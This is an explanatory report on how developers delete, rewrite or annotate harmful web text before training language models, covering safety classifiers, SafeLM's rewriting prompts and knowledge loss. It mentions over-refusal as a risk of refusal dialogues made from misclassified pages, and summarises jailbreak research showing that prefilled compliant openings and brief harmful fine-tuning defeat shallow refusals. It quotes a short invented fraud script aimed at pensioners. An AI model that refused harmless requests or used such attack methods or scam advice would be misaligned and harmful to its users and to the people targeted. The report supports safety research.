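# Rewriting and annotating harmful training text: what language models learn and what knowledge is lost

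## What can be done with a harmful document in the training data

Large language models learn from text, mostly from the web, and some of it is harmful, such as guides to fraud, praise of terrorism, and forums that encourage self-harm. A developer who finds such a document can keep it, delete it, rewrite it to add context and an ethical explanation, or leave the original text in place and add commentary. Rewriting and annotation are together called recontextualising, though "recontextualization" is also the name of an unrelated reinforcement-learning technique, the subject of *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. Researchers want to know whether a model trained on the altered text behaves safely, whether it can still produce harmful output, and what knowledge it loses. Almost all the direct evidence comes from models with 135 million to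 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), far smaller than the assistants most people use.

### Pretraining, post-training and the web

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each one from those before it. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, whether that is a recipe or a threat. In post-training, developers use example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to teach it to respond as an assistant. The model usually learns to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Pretraining supplies the vast majority of the data and most of the model's knowledge.

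Developers commonly take training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or from cleaned collections such as C4 and FineWeb, all of which are too large for anyone to read before use. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had a language model label a million pages from each of the three. They separated "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which only discuss it, such as a news report on a riot or a guide to suicide prevention.

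| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

FineWeb is nearly as toxic as the raw archive, although its makers had already filtered it. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to filters that look for forbidden words, which can miss a politely worded page of bad advice and throw out a medical article because it mentions self-harm. The percentages are rough, since the labelling model found only 79% of the toxic pages in a set that experts had marked by hand. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which used a different classifier, reports 27.6 billion harmful tokens in a 500-billion-token sample, or 5.5%.

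### Why refusal training alone has proved fragile

For years the standard approach was to train the model on harmful documents and teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that this teaching can change little beyond the first few words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an assistant model from Meta, opened its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Such an opening makes a harmful answer much less likely even in a model without safety training. When the corresponding base model, which had none, was made to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

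Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first words of a compliant answer, the rate at which safety-trained models produced harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, was more damaging. Six weight updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, from 1.5% to 87.9%.

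Qi and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training data and the reward. People who write example answers for an assistant do not naturally write one that starts to help with a burglary and then stops. Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, does not train the model to recover in this way either, because once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

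A company can weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model of 1.7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, and its average attack success rate rose by 11.58 percentage points.

This evidence does not prove that post-training has to be shallow. Qi and colleagues also made models more robust by adding training examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. A newer post-training method, in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, and the effect lasted well past the opening words. The evidence of fragility comes from the usual methods, and better ones would weaken the argument for intervening earlier.

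### The "model raising" proposal

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious version of that argument in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They point out that early models were so weak that developers worked on making them stronger and added safety once strength had become a problem, so nobody chose the order "capabilities first, values second" on principle. They propose redesigning the pretraining text so that models learn values from the first token.

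One proposal is to present all of a model's training text from the standpoint of a single "I". A line such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" would come before the novel. A biography of a scientist who falsified data would include the reader's thought that one lie required more lies. Some of the text would become conversations in which the "I" is a pupil or a grandchild. The material would range from simple definitions of honesty to dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. This training is expected to make it harder for the model to use its skills against its values, because it would have learned both from the same sentences.

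That is a conjecture, and the proposal contains no experiment. Aydin and colleagues also concede some drawbacks. Someone has to choose the values before training starts. Companies may prefer a neutral base model that they can adapt to many products. And rewriting text on this scale requires existing language models, whose own values come from the post-training that Aydin and colleagues call "lipstick on a pig". They reply that such a model is a good enough teacher as long as nobody is trying to subvert it. *Formal Raising* (2026) also objects that the proposal leaves open how anyone would inspect or check the values that the text conveys. Three of the proposal's five authors have since joined Minder and colleagues in testing a narrower version, which adds short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents.

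### One page under four treatments

Take an invented web page that advises its readers on talking pensioners out of their savings.

| Treatment | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Kept | "Lonely pensioners are the easiest money there is. Make friends first, bring up the investment later, and keep the family out of it." |
| Deleted | Nothing. Another page takes its place. |
| Rewritten | "Some fraudsters befriend lonely pensioners before they offer an investment, and try to keep relatives from hearing about it. Victims can lose savings they have no time to rebuild. If a new friend brings up money, call the bank." |
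| Annotated | The original three lines of advice, and then: "This treats lonely people as prey. I wouldn't help anyone do it, though I'd gladly explain the trick to someone worried about a parent." |

An annotation can be much shorter than this one, down to a single tag or the word "unsafe". The differences between the treatments become exact in the quantity that pretraining minimises:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

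Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns it given the preceding tokens. The factor $m_t$ is normally 1. Developers can apply a loss mask by setting it to 0, so that the model still reads the token but isn't trained to produce it.

Training on a page of harmful advice makes the model more likely to produce that advice and similar text. Deleting the page removes its tokens from the training loss, and masking the whole page has nearly the same effect. Rewriting the page replaces the advice with a warning, which the model learns to write instead. Annotating the page without masking trains the model to write the advice and then disapprove of it. Minder and colleagues chose this form for their main run. Masking only the advice in an annotated page would train the model to write only the disapproval.

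Developers still usually combine deletion with post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data before pretraining, followed by separate safety training. The best-known test of rewriting comes from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a combination of rewritten documents, refusal dialogues and tags.

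### Disposition and ability

Training on the pensioner page can affect both the model's disposition to refuse or warn when a user asks for a script to use on an elderly neighbour, and its ability to write a script that would work if it does comply. A model can have this ability but seldom show it, and a model that isn't disposed to refuse may still lack the ability to help.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set a tiny fraction of the weights to zero in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which sharply reduced the models' harmful answers. The models could still recognise a harmful request, refuse it and explain the risk. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that the knowledge had survived. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude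 that developers should pursue hard limits on what a model can do as a separate goal from alignment.

A low ASR is mainly evidence about a model's willingness to comply. A model that refuses every request scores zero, even if it could have written good scripts. A confused model can also score low, because graders usually look for harmful help and pass any answer without it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that had passed as harmless, from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. The same doubt presumably applies to very small models in English.

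Deletion targets a model's ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deleted text on dangerous biology so that the model would never acquire the knowledge and an attacker would have little to extract, although the filtered models could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. Recontextualising works mainly on the model's disposition, and its effect on ability is much less certain.

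### The dispute over rewriting and deletion

Maini and colleagues start from the premise that post-training redirects or suppresses what a model learned earlier but does not remove it. That is a reason to delete harmful documents, but they give two reasons against it. Deletion discards facts, and a model should know about the Holocaust and understand what it meant. They also argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. In their tests, training on only the safest documents made a model more compliant with harmful requests. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as a model that "knows about" a topic but is less inclined to act on it.

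The point about recognition has some independent support. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on varying shares of toxic text. More toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later methods could suppress with less harm to other abilities. This result supports annotation more than rewriting, because the models had read the toxic originals.

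Evidence from fine-tuning favours rewriting more directly. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), correcting harmful examples reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of bad examples, more than deleting them did. Telling the rewriting model to attend to safety brought no measurable gain over a neutral correction. Pretraining may not work the same way, but if it does, accurate content may matter more than the moral commentary around it.

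The argument against rewriting is that the rewritten pensioner page still lists the fraudster's moves in order, so a reader can easily turn the description back into instructions. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reversal in an artificial world, where a model of 135 million parameters learned which invented drugs cause which effects. "Drug B leads to heart failure" counted as harmless, since a patient might need to know it, while naming drug B to someone who wanted to cause heart failure counted as harmful. Deleting the harmful direction from the training data, or rewriting it as a warning, did not stop the model from supplying it under attack. The rewrites came from simple templates, so more careful ones might do better, but the reasoning applies to any text that keeps the facts. Li, Tang and colleagues propose a form of annotation as a remedy.

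A model may also learn less from a rewrite than from the original. Maini and colleagues print the start of a rewritten web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In it, a child asks a parent about "a postcard from a long time ago", and the excerpt gives neither the town nor the year. The overall effect of such losses is disputed. Maini and colleagues report that SafeLM performs competitively on standard benchmarks, while Shang and colleagues find it substantially weaker than its ordinarily pretrained counterpart after identical post-training.

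The best way to handle a harmful document depends largely on the kind of harm. Deleting the pensioner page would probably achieve little, because a model can learn to write a warm, pressing letter from innocent sales copy. A rare laboratory procedure is hard to carry out without the missing facts, so a rewrite that keeps those facts is still dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but still treats it as the safer option for as long as post-training safeguards remain weak.

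## Scoring documents and deciding which ones to change

Developers use language models to search hundreds of millions of pages for harmful documents to rewrite or annotate. Maini and colleagues had one model label a sample of web pages, trained a small, fast classifier on labels of this kind, and then scored their training data with that classifier and a second language model. They gave each page a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and used it to decide what to do with the page.

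### The scale from 0 to 5

GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, labeled pages from FineWeb using a written rubric. It gave each page a score and a brief reason, such as "hate speech" or "financial advice".

| Score | Typical content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe; suitable for children |
| 1 | Mild profanity such as "damn", a passing reference to alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer, a brief mention of a controversial topic |
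| 3 | Stereotypes about a group, non-graphic sexual content, a brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activity |
| 5 | Threats, calls to violence, instructions for harmful acts, private personal data |

A page's score depends only on its worst content. The invented pensioner page would get a 5 because it gives instructions for a crime.

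The rubric often scores a page on its subject matter, regardless of how the page treats it. A news report that briefly mentions a stabbing qualifies for a 3 even if it condemns the attacker. The scale lacks Mendu and colleagues' distinction between toxic and topical pages.

### Two scorers and the higher score

The small classifier starts from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represent its meaning. A final layer converts those numbers into a probability for each of the six scores. Maini and colleagues used gte-base, which has 137 million parameters. They mixed 30,000 FineWeb pages with 9,000 more toxic examples, a third of them from the internet forum 4chan, because FineWeb alone contains too little harmful text to learn from. The classifier reads 512 tokens at a time and gives a longer page the highest score of any of its parts.

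The second scorer is Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model that applies the same rubric as GPT-4o-mini. The final score is the higher of the two:

$$s(d) = \max\big(s_{\text{embedding}}(d),\; s_{\text{Qwen}}(d)\big)$$

A harmful page goes undetected only if both scorers miss it, but either scorer can wrongly flag a safe page. Maini and colleagues accepted these false alarms because they cared most about recall, the share of unsafe pages caught. They wanted to keep harmful text out of the data they treated as safe.

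They also pushed the embedding classifiers towards recall during training. Most web pages are safe, so a classifier can achieve a low average error by calling nearly everything safe. To counter this, they multiplied the loss on unsafe examples by a factor $\lambda$:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log q(y_i \mid d_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = 0 \\ \lambda & \text{if } y_i > 0 \end{cases}$$

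Here $y_i$ is the correct score for page $d_i$, and $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to that score. The weight $\lambda$ is 100 for the larger embedding models. Suppose that 1% of pages of a certain kind are unsafe ($p = 0.01$). Without the weight, the classifier minimises its loss by giving such a page a 1% chance of being unsafe. With the weight, the best prediction is $\lambda p / (\lambda p + 1 - p)$, or about 50%, so the classifier learns to flag pages as unsafe even when they are probably harmless.

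### How well the scorers agree with GPT-4o-mini

Maini and colleagues compared the classifiers on pages that GPT-4o-mini had labelled and that were not used for training. They measured recall with two cut-offs for unsafe pages, a score of at least 1 and a score of at least 3. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pages that are correctly flagged, and is averaged here over all six scores.

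| Classifier | Recall from score 1 | Recall from score 3 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3.1% | 9.3% | – |
| Llama Guard | 10.4% | 26.5% | – |
| gte-base | 77.5% | 68.2% | 0.41 |
| gte-large | 88.5% | 65.6% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90.1% | 78.2% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89.4% | 52.3% | 0.35 |
| gte-base and Qwen combined | 95.4% | 74.8% | 0.36 |

The profanity checker used to filter the Pile, an older training collection, missed more than 90% of the unsafe pages at either cut-off. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, did little better, though Meta built it to check conversations, not to catch isolated mild swear words. The combined scorer has the best recall with the cut-off at score 1, but its F1 is lower than gte-base's alone.

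The appendix also contains confusion matrices, which count the pages with each combination of labelled and predicted score. GPT-4o-mini had scored 2,548 of the 3,001 test pages as 0, meaning safe. The combined scorer gave 671 of those a higher score, a false-positive rate of 26%. It missed only 22 of the 453 unsafe pages. Of the 1,102 pages it flagged, 61% were safe according to GPT-4o-mini.

The matrices are less reliable for the high scores. In the combined matrix, 23 safe pages have a 5, but gte-base gave a 5 to only 11 safe pages and Qwen to none. Taking the higher of the two scores can't produce extra fives, so the matrices probably come from different versions of the classifier. The gte-large matrix also implies 67% recall at a threshold of 1, well below the 88.5% in the comparison.

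All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which makes mistakes of its own. Some of the errors that Maini and colleagues document are nevertheless obvious to any reader:

- Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The article opens with a joke about the sun as a glowing ball that sends radiation at anyone who goes outside.
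- A smaller Llama model gave a 3 to rainfall projections for a valley in British Columbia, citing "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity".
- Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten children, citing illegal activity.

The final scorer used none of these models. The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers had scored 0, which helps explain Llama 3.1-8B's high recall.

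### Which scores lead to which treatment

SafeLM's pipeline leaves pages scored 0 unchanged. A language model rewrites pages scored 1 to 3 in an educational style. Maini and colleagues considered rewriting insufficient for pages scored 4 or 5, so they turned these into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses, and then turned the dialogues into short moral lessons. The pensioner page would become a dialogue and then a lesson. A separate step inserts warning tags into unsafe text.

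Minder and colleagues set a higher threshold for their first-person comments. They scored their data with the gte-large classifier that Maini and colleagues had released, and added comments to every page that scored 3 or more. These pages made up 5.5% of the training tokens. They also added comments to a random sample of lower-scoring text of the same size in tokens, so that the comments would not appear only after harmful text.

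The two rules would change very different amounts of text. In the collection that Minder and colleagues scored, 77.4% of distinct documents scored 0, and 4.7% scored 3 or more. SafeLM's rule would rewrite 20.6% of that collection and turn another 2% into refusals and moral lessons. Most of the rewritten documents would be ones that scored 1 or 2, where the supposed harm may be a mild swear word or an investment tip without a disclaimer.

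### Why most flagged pages can be harmless

A scorer with good recall and a modest false-positive rate can still flag more harmless documents than harmful ones, because harmless documents are much more common. In an invented example, 5% of one million documents are harmful, and the scorer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It catches 45,000 of the 50,000 harmful documents but also flags 95,000 of the 950,000 harmless ones. If the developer changes every flagged document, about 68% of the changed documents will have been harmless.

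For any share of harmful documents $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the harmless share of the changed documents is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + r\pi}$$

A higher threshold lowers both $r$ and $f$. The second row below assumes that a higher threshold reduces recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 2%. The third row uses the original threshold but assumes that harmful documents are rarer.

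| Illustrative case | Harmful, changed | Harmful, missed | Harmless, changed | Harmless share of changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% harmful, low threshold | 45,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 68% |
| 5% harmful, higher threshold | 35,000 | 15,000 | 19,000 | 35% |
| 1% harmful, low threshold | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 92% |

The higher threshold spares 76,000 harmless documents but lets through 10,000 more harmful ones. The confusion matrix for gte-base shows the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini had given 151 of the 3,001 test pages, again 5%, a score of 3 or more. A developer who changes every page that gte-base scores 1 or higher would change 138 of those 151 pages and 404 others. With a cut-off of 3, the developer would change 103 of the 151 and 96 others.

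This effect also makes test results misleading. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, used one test set that was 43.7% harmful and another that was entirely harmful. Broad classifiers do well on such sets, but one of them, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, had a precision of 11.4% on real user traffic, where only a few percent of messages are harmful. Some of its false alarms may reflect a wider definition of harm, since it also covers categories such as privacy and elections that the Polish scheme leaves out.

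Minder and colleagues found a similar problem in their own training data when they had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, rescore a sample of the flagged pages. Of 975 pages that the classifier had scored 5, Claude confirmed the score for 2.7% and gave 61% a 0 or 1. It also lowered 85% of the threes and 98% of the fours. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, chemical safety data sheets, source code, search-engine spam and lists of piracy keywords. Weighted by how common each score was, these results imply that at least 62% of the flagged documents should have scored below the threshold. The harmful share is therefore probably much smaller than the 5.5% that was flagged.

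Base rates alone can't explain such a poor result, because the same type of classifier also gave a score of 5 to about 1% of pages in Maini and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o-mini agreed on 19 of the 28 pages. Claude may score more leniently than GPT-4o-mini. The text was also different, and the classifier's training data of ordinary web pages and abusive comments probably included few chemical data sheets. The audit covered only pages with a score of 3 or more, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

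### What a false positive costs

Under annotation, a wrongly flagged page stays in the training data and gains a comment of about 53 tokens on average. Minder and colleagues told the commenting model to write only one short sentence when the text was benign, so this step can partly correct the classifier's mistakes. They also blocked the rest of the page from attending to the comment, so the model being trained learns to continue the original text as if the comment weren't there.

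They annotate benign text on purpose, so a benign document wrongly flagged as harmful mostly just adds to that group. In their tests at 1.7 billion parameters, commenting only on harmful pages made the model worse at following its written values and easier to manipulate into harmful answers. They could therefore choose a threshold that caught more harmful documents, even if it also flagged more benign ones. The main drawback was the computation needed, about 13,000 GPU-hours to write comments for 51.4 million documents.

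When a harmless page is misclassified as harmful and rewritten, its original wording is lost, along with any fact that the rewriting model leaves out. Maini and colleagues' rewriting instructions are also written for pages that were classified correctly. Under most of them, the model must present "a very sensitive topic" to schoolchildren and explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive. It would get those instructions even for a misclassified page of Christmas worksheets. The result is worse for a harmless page with a score of 4 or 5, which becomes a dialogue in which someone refuses a request based on the page. Enough of these dialogues could teach a language model to over-refuse, meaning to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

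These errors affect deletion just as much. Maini and colleagues found that training a model on only the safest documents, those with a score of 0, made it more compliant with harmful requests. If the 3,001 test pages are typical, this filter would have removed more than a third of the data, and most of the removed pages would have been harmless. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a more precise filter would do.

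## Rewriting a document so that it carries context and limits

Maini and colleagues group SafeLM's altered text into three datasets. SafeWeb contains the rewritten pages, RefuseWeb contains the refusal dialogues, and Moral Education contains the moral lessons made from those dialogues.

Researchers first rewrote web text to make it more useful for training, not to make it safer. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), also led by Maini, used a small language model to restate web pages in cleaner formats such as questions and answers, which made pretraining more than three times faster. By 2025 rewriting had become the main way to produce artificial pretraining text, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study from DatologyAI, a data company where Maini also works. SafeWeb uses the same technique, with added instructions to include warnings and ethical explanation.

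### The SafeWeb prompts

The source pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, rewrote them into more than 100 billion tokens of text. For each page, the software picked one of several prompts at random, and each prompt asked for a different format. Maini and colleagues give the number of prompts as 12, but their appendix prints seven:

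- a podcast episode
- a textbook chapter
- a script for a teacher to read aloud
- a TED Talk
- a conversation between a parent and a child
- a conversation between two friends
- a YouTube Kids video

All seven prompts ask for text suited to children of middle-school age, roughly 11 to 14. The model must keep the page's core ideas but remove or rephrase anything harmful, traumatic or close to propaganda. Next to each sensitive idea, it must explain why the idea is sensitive. Every sentence must also be safe when read out of context.

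The rule about single sentences presumably exists because a model can reproduce a sentence without the warning that came after it. But the rule does little to keep a method out of the text. "Some fraudsters befriend lonely people before they mention money" and "They often ask for secrecy" are each harmless alone, but together they describe how the fraud works.

The other instructions can conflict. The core idea of the invented pensioner page is its harmful advice, so the model can't keep the core idea and remove the harm. None of the seven prompts specifies how much practical detail may stay, and none requires names, dates or figures. An 8-billion-parameter model has to resolve such conflicts and decide how much detail to keep for each page.

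Rewrites from earlier prompts had lost even more information. Maini and colleagues first asked the much larger Llama-3.1-70B to summarise the main points and avoid explicit details, but it often skipped critical information. A second prompt asked for a disclaimer and an educational framing. The results had better context, but they were sometimes too long and still left out key points. The prompt that worked best asked for a teacher's script, with instructions to retain as much knowledge as possible and to confront students with sensitive topics instead of avoiding them. The researchers also had GPT-4o write model answers and suggest changes to the prompts.

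### Refusals, and articles made from refusals

For RefuseWeb, the rewriting model turns a page into a dialogue between a "User" and an "Assistant". The user's request has to contain problematic elements from the page, such as fraud, harassment or hacking. The assistant's reply follows five rules:

1. Acknowledge the request without judging the person.
2. Say clearly that you can't fulfil it.
3. Explain briefly why it is inappropriate or harmful.
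4. Suggest a constructive alternative where there is one.
5. Stay respectful throughout.

Maini and colleagues later replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher" to vary the dialogues. SafeLM learns to write both the request and the refusal unless the developer masks the request.

Moral Education starts from these dialogues. Llama-3.1-8B converts each one into a paragraph or short article that could plausibly appear on an educational website or an ethics blog. It writes in the third person, adds headings and transitions, and keeps the ethical message of the refusal. Maini and colleagues prompt it to focus on the principle rather than the particular request. They wanted the model being trained to encounter ethical principles outside conversations too, as people do. But Llama works from the dialogue rather than the original page, so facts that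 the dialogue left out are probably lost.

### The pensioner page in all three forms

The pensioner page has a score of 5, so it would not normally enter SafeWeb. The SafeWeb version below shows what would happen if both scorers underrated the page, giving it 3 or less. All three texts are invented, but they follow the prompts.

| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeWeb (teacher's script) | "Today's topic is sensitive because it's about people who get hurt. Some criminals befriend lonely pensioners to get at their savings. They wait before they mention an investment, and they ask the person not to tell the family. That is cruel, and it's a crime. If this happens to your grandmother, tell an adult you trust." |
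| RefuseWeb | Carla asks a bank clerk how to get a lonely pensioner to invest without telling the family. The clerk understands that she wants to earn money but can't help with this, because it would use someone's loneliness to take their savings. He offers to explain how honest advisers find clients. |
| Moral Education | "Respecting trust. Loneliness can make people quicker to rely on a stranger. It is wrong to exploit that for money, and the harm can last long after the money is gone." |

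The three versions keep very different amounts of the original information.

| Statement | SafeWeb | RefuseWeb | Moral Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| This fraud exists | Yes | Only as a request | In general terms |
| It targets lonely pensioners | Yes | Yes | Lonely people, with no mention of age |
| Its warning signs | Yes | Both signs appear, but not as warnings | No |
| Its working steps | Yes, in order | Investment and secrecy only | No |

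In the SafeWeb version, the warning signs that a grandchild needs are also steps that a fraudster could use. A developer could keep what the victim is able to observe and drop what only the offender needs, such as the wording of a message, ways to find lonely people, or ways to move the money. That rule would suit fraud and grooming, but it would help less with a laboratory procedure, which has no victim who could spot the signs in time.

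Moral Education avoids the problem by omitting almost all the facts. Its article could train a model to express disapproval of this fraud, but a model trained on nothing else about the subject would lack the facts needed to warn people about it.

### How strong the rewriting model has to be

Maini and colleagues tried models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters for rewriting and chose Llama-3.1-8B as the best balance of speed, fluency and depth of context. They do not report how many facts its rewrites keep.

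Other research supports using a fairly small model, at least for ordinary web text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had Google's Gemma 3 models rewrite the same kind of educational web pages. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on an equal mix of rewritten and original text and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. In one prompt, they asked for a math word problem with a solution. In another, called guided rewriting, they told the model to plan as an expert would and then rewrite the page in its author's voice.

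| Size of rewriting model | Word problems | Guided rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| 1 billion | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| 4 billion | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| 12 billion | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 27 billion | 14.8 | 14.2 |

For word problems, using a model larger than 1 billion parameters didn't help. Guided rewriting worked best with a 4-billion-parameter model, and Niklaus and colleagues suggest that its several steps require a more capable model. The SafeWeb prompts also make several demands at once, so they are probably more like guided rewriting than word problems. In *BeyondWeb*, text produced by Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters led to average benchmark scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%, so most of the gain came between 1 and 3 billion.

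Results can vary much more in a specialised field. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, rewrote French medical web pages to train a model that classifies medical text and picks out terms. For each task, they scored the datasets on a scale from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The unaltered pages averaged 50.4. Pages rewritten by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 97.6, while those rewritten with the same recipe by the larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.4. Pages rewritten by MedGemma-27B, which was built for medicine, scored 22.2. The scale exaggerates small differences, but the results show that a developer can't choose a rewriting model by its size or speciality alone.

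The compute required depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. An earlier project, REWIRE, used guided rewriting with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and needed about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens. At those rates, rewriting a dataset of SafeWeb's size would take about 3,000 GPU-hours with the small model and about 88,000 with the large one. An 8-billion-parameter model would presumably fall in between.

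### Errors and omissions

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether rewritten text is true. When Niklaus and colleagues asked SmolLM2 for word problems, 23% of its outputs contained no digits, and only 57.3% of its equations were correct, compared with 78.9% for Qwen 3, a model of the same size. But across four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.6 on average, against 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. A dataset can therefore raise a model's average score while teaching it thousands of false statements, and the same kind of error in a rewritten page on drug overdoses could be dangerous.

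A rewriting model is especially likely to invent things when the page contains little information. Huang and colleagues therefore first used their model to identify pages with too little medical content, and discarded them. None of the seven SafeWeb prompts includes such a step. The pensioner page is only three lines long, so a model that turns it into a podcast episode has to add material that isn't on the page. It might add sound general advice or a made-up case with a made-up sum of money.

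Omission may be the more common fault. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, checked whether rewrites of 30,000 pages supported, omitted or contradicted each key point of the original. They compared two prompting methods with a small model they had trained to rewrite faithfully. The trained model preserved 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than the prompted models. One of the prompted models had 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't make a rewrite faithful.

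Yu and Xiong trained their model with reinforcement learning. For an original page $x$ and its rewrite $x'$, the reward was

$$r(x,x') = \lambda_1\,[Q(x')-Q(x)] + \lambda_2\,\mathbf{1}[B(x,x')\ge 0.65] + \lambda_3\,\mathbf{1}[S(x,x')=1] + \lambda_4\,\mathbf{1}[\ell(x')\le 1.25\,\ell(x)]$$

Here $Q$ is a quality rating, $B$ is BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and $\ell$ is length. $S$ equals 1 if both texts have the same structure, such as headings and lists. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the $\lambda$ terms are weights. The reward is highest when the model improves the page while keeping its meaning, its structure and roughly its length.

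Faithful rewriting also made better training data. In the largest comparison, 2.8-billion-parameter models trained on the original text alone averaged 35.4. Adding text rewritten with the 2024 method lowered the average to 34.0, while adding the faithful rewrites raised it to 36.7.

SafeWeb could not use this reward unchanged, because turning a page into a podcast changes its structure and explaining every sensitive idea may make it much longer. The similarity term would also reward the model for keeping the harmful advice. A suitable reward would have to distinguish facts worth keeping from instructions that should be removed, a distinction the SafeWeb prompts don't make.

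Some rewriting stays close to its source. *ReScraper* (2026), a system that cleans web pages and rewrites some of them, achieved a mean BERTScore of 0.89 between rewrite and source, but it was tidying pages rather than recasting them for children. A rewrite with a high similarity score can also still contain a serious mistake, since a sentence that has lost the word "not" looks much like the original.

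### Vague text and a check that misses it

A rewrite can keep the main point of a page and still become vague. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) used rewritten versions of genuine entertainment articles to test how language models judge the news. The rewrites averaged 139 words, down from 231, and scored only 0.52 on a measure of how many names from the original remained. Yet in a manual review of ten rewrites, nine had kept the key facts well enough for the test. Names matter more in training data, because a model can't learn who did something from an article that no longer mentions them.

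The vagueness can come from the prompt as well as from a weak model. In the early SafeWeb trials, Llama-3.1-70B skipped critical details because the prompt told it to summarise and avoid them. A stronger model may follow such an instruction more thoroughly.

Maini and colleagues counted phrases from a list of harmful expressions in 14 categories and found far fewer in the rewritten data than in the original pages. They expected some to remain, because an explanation of a harm has to name it. But the list is crude. It includes "investment scam", which doesn't occur in the original pensioner page but could easily occur in a good warning about it, and "suicide hotline", so a rewrite that tells readers where to find help can raise the count. The count can show that the vocabulary has changed, but it can't detect a lost fact or a harmful instruction in polite language.

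### One voice or many

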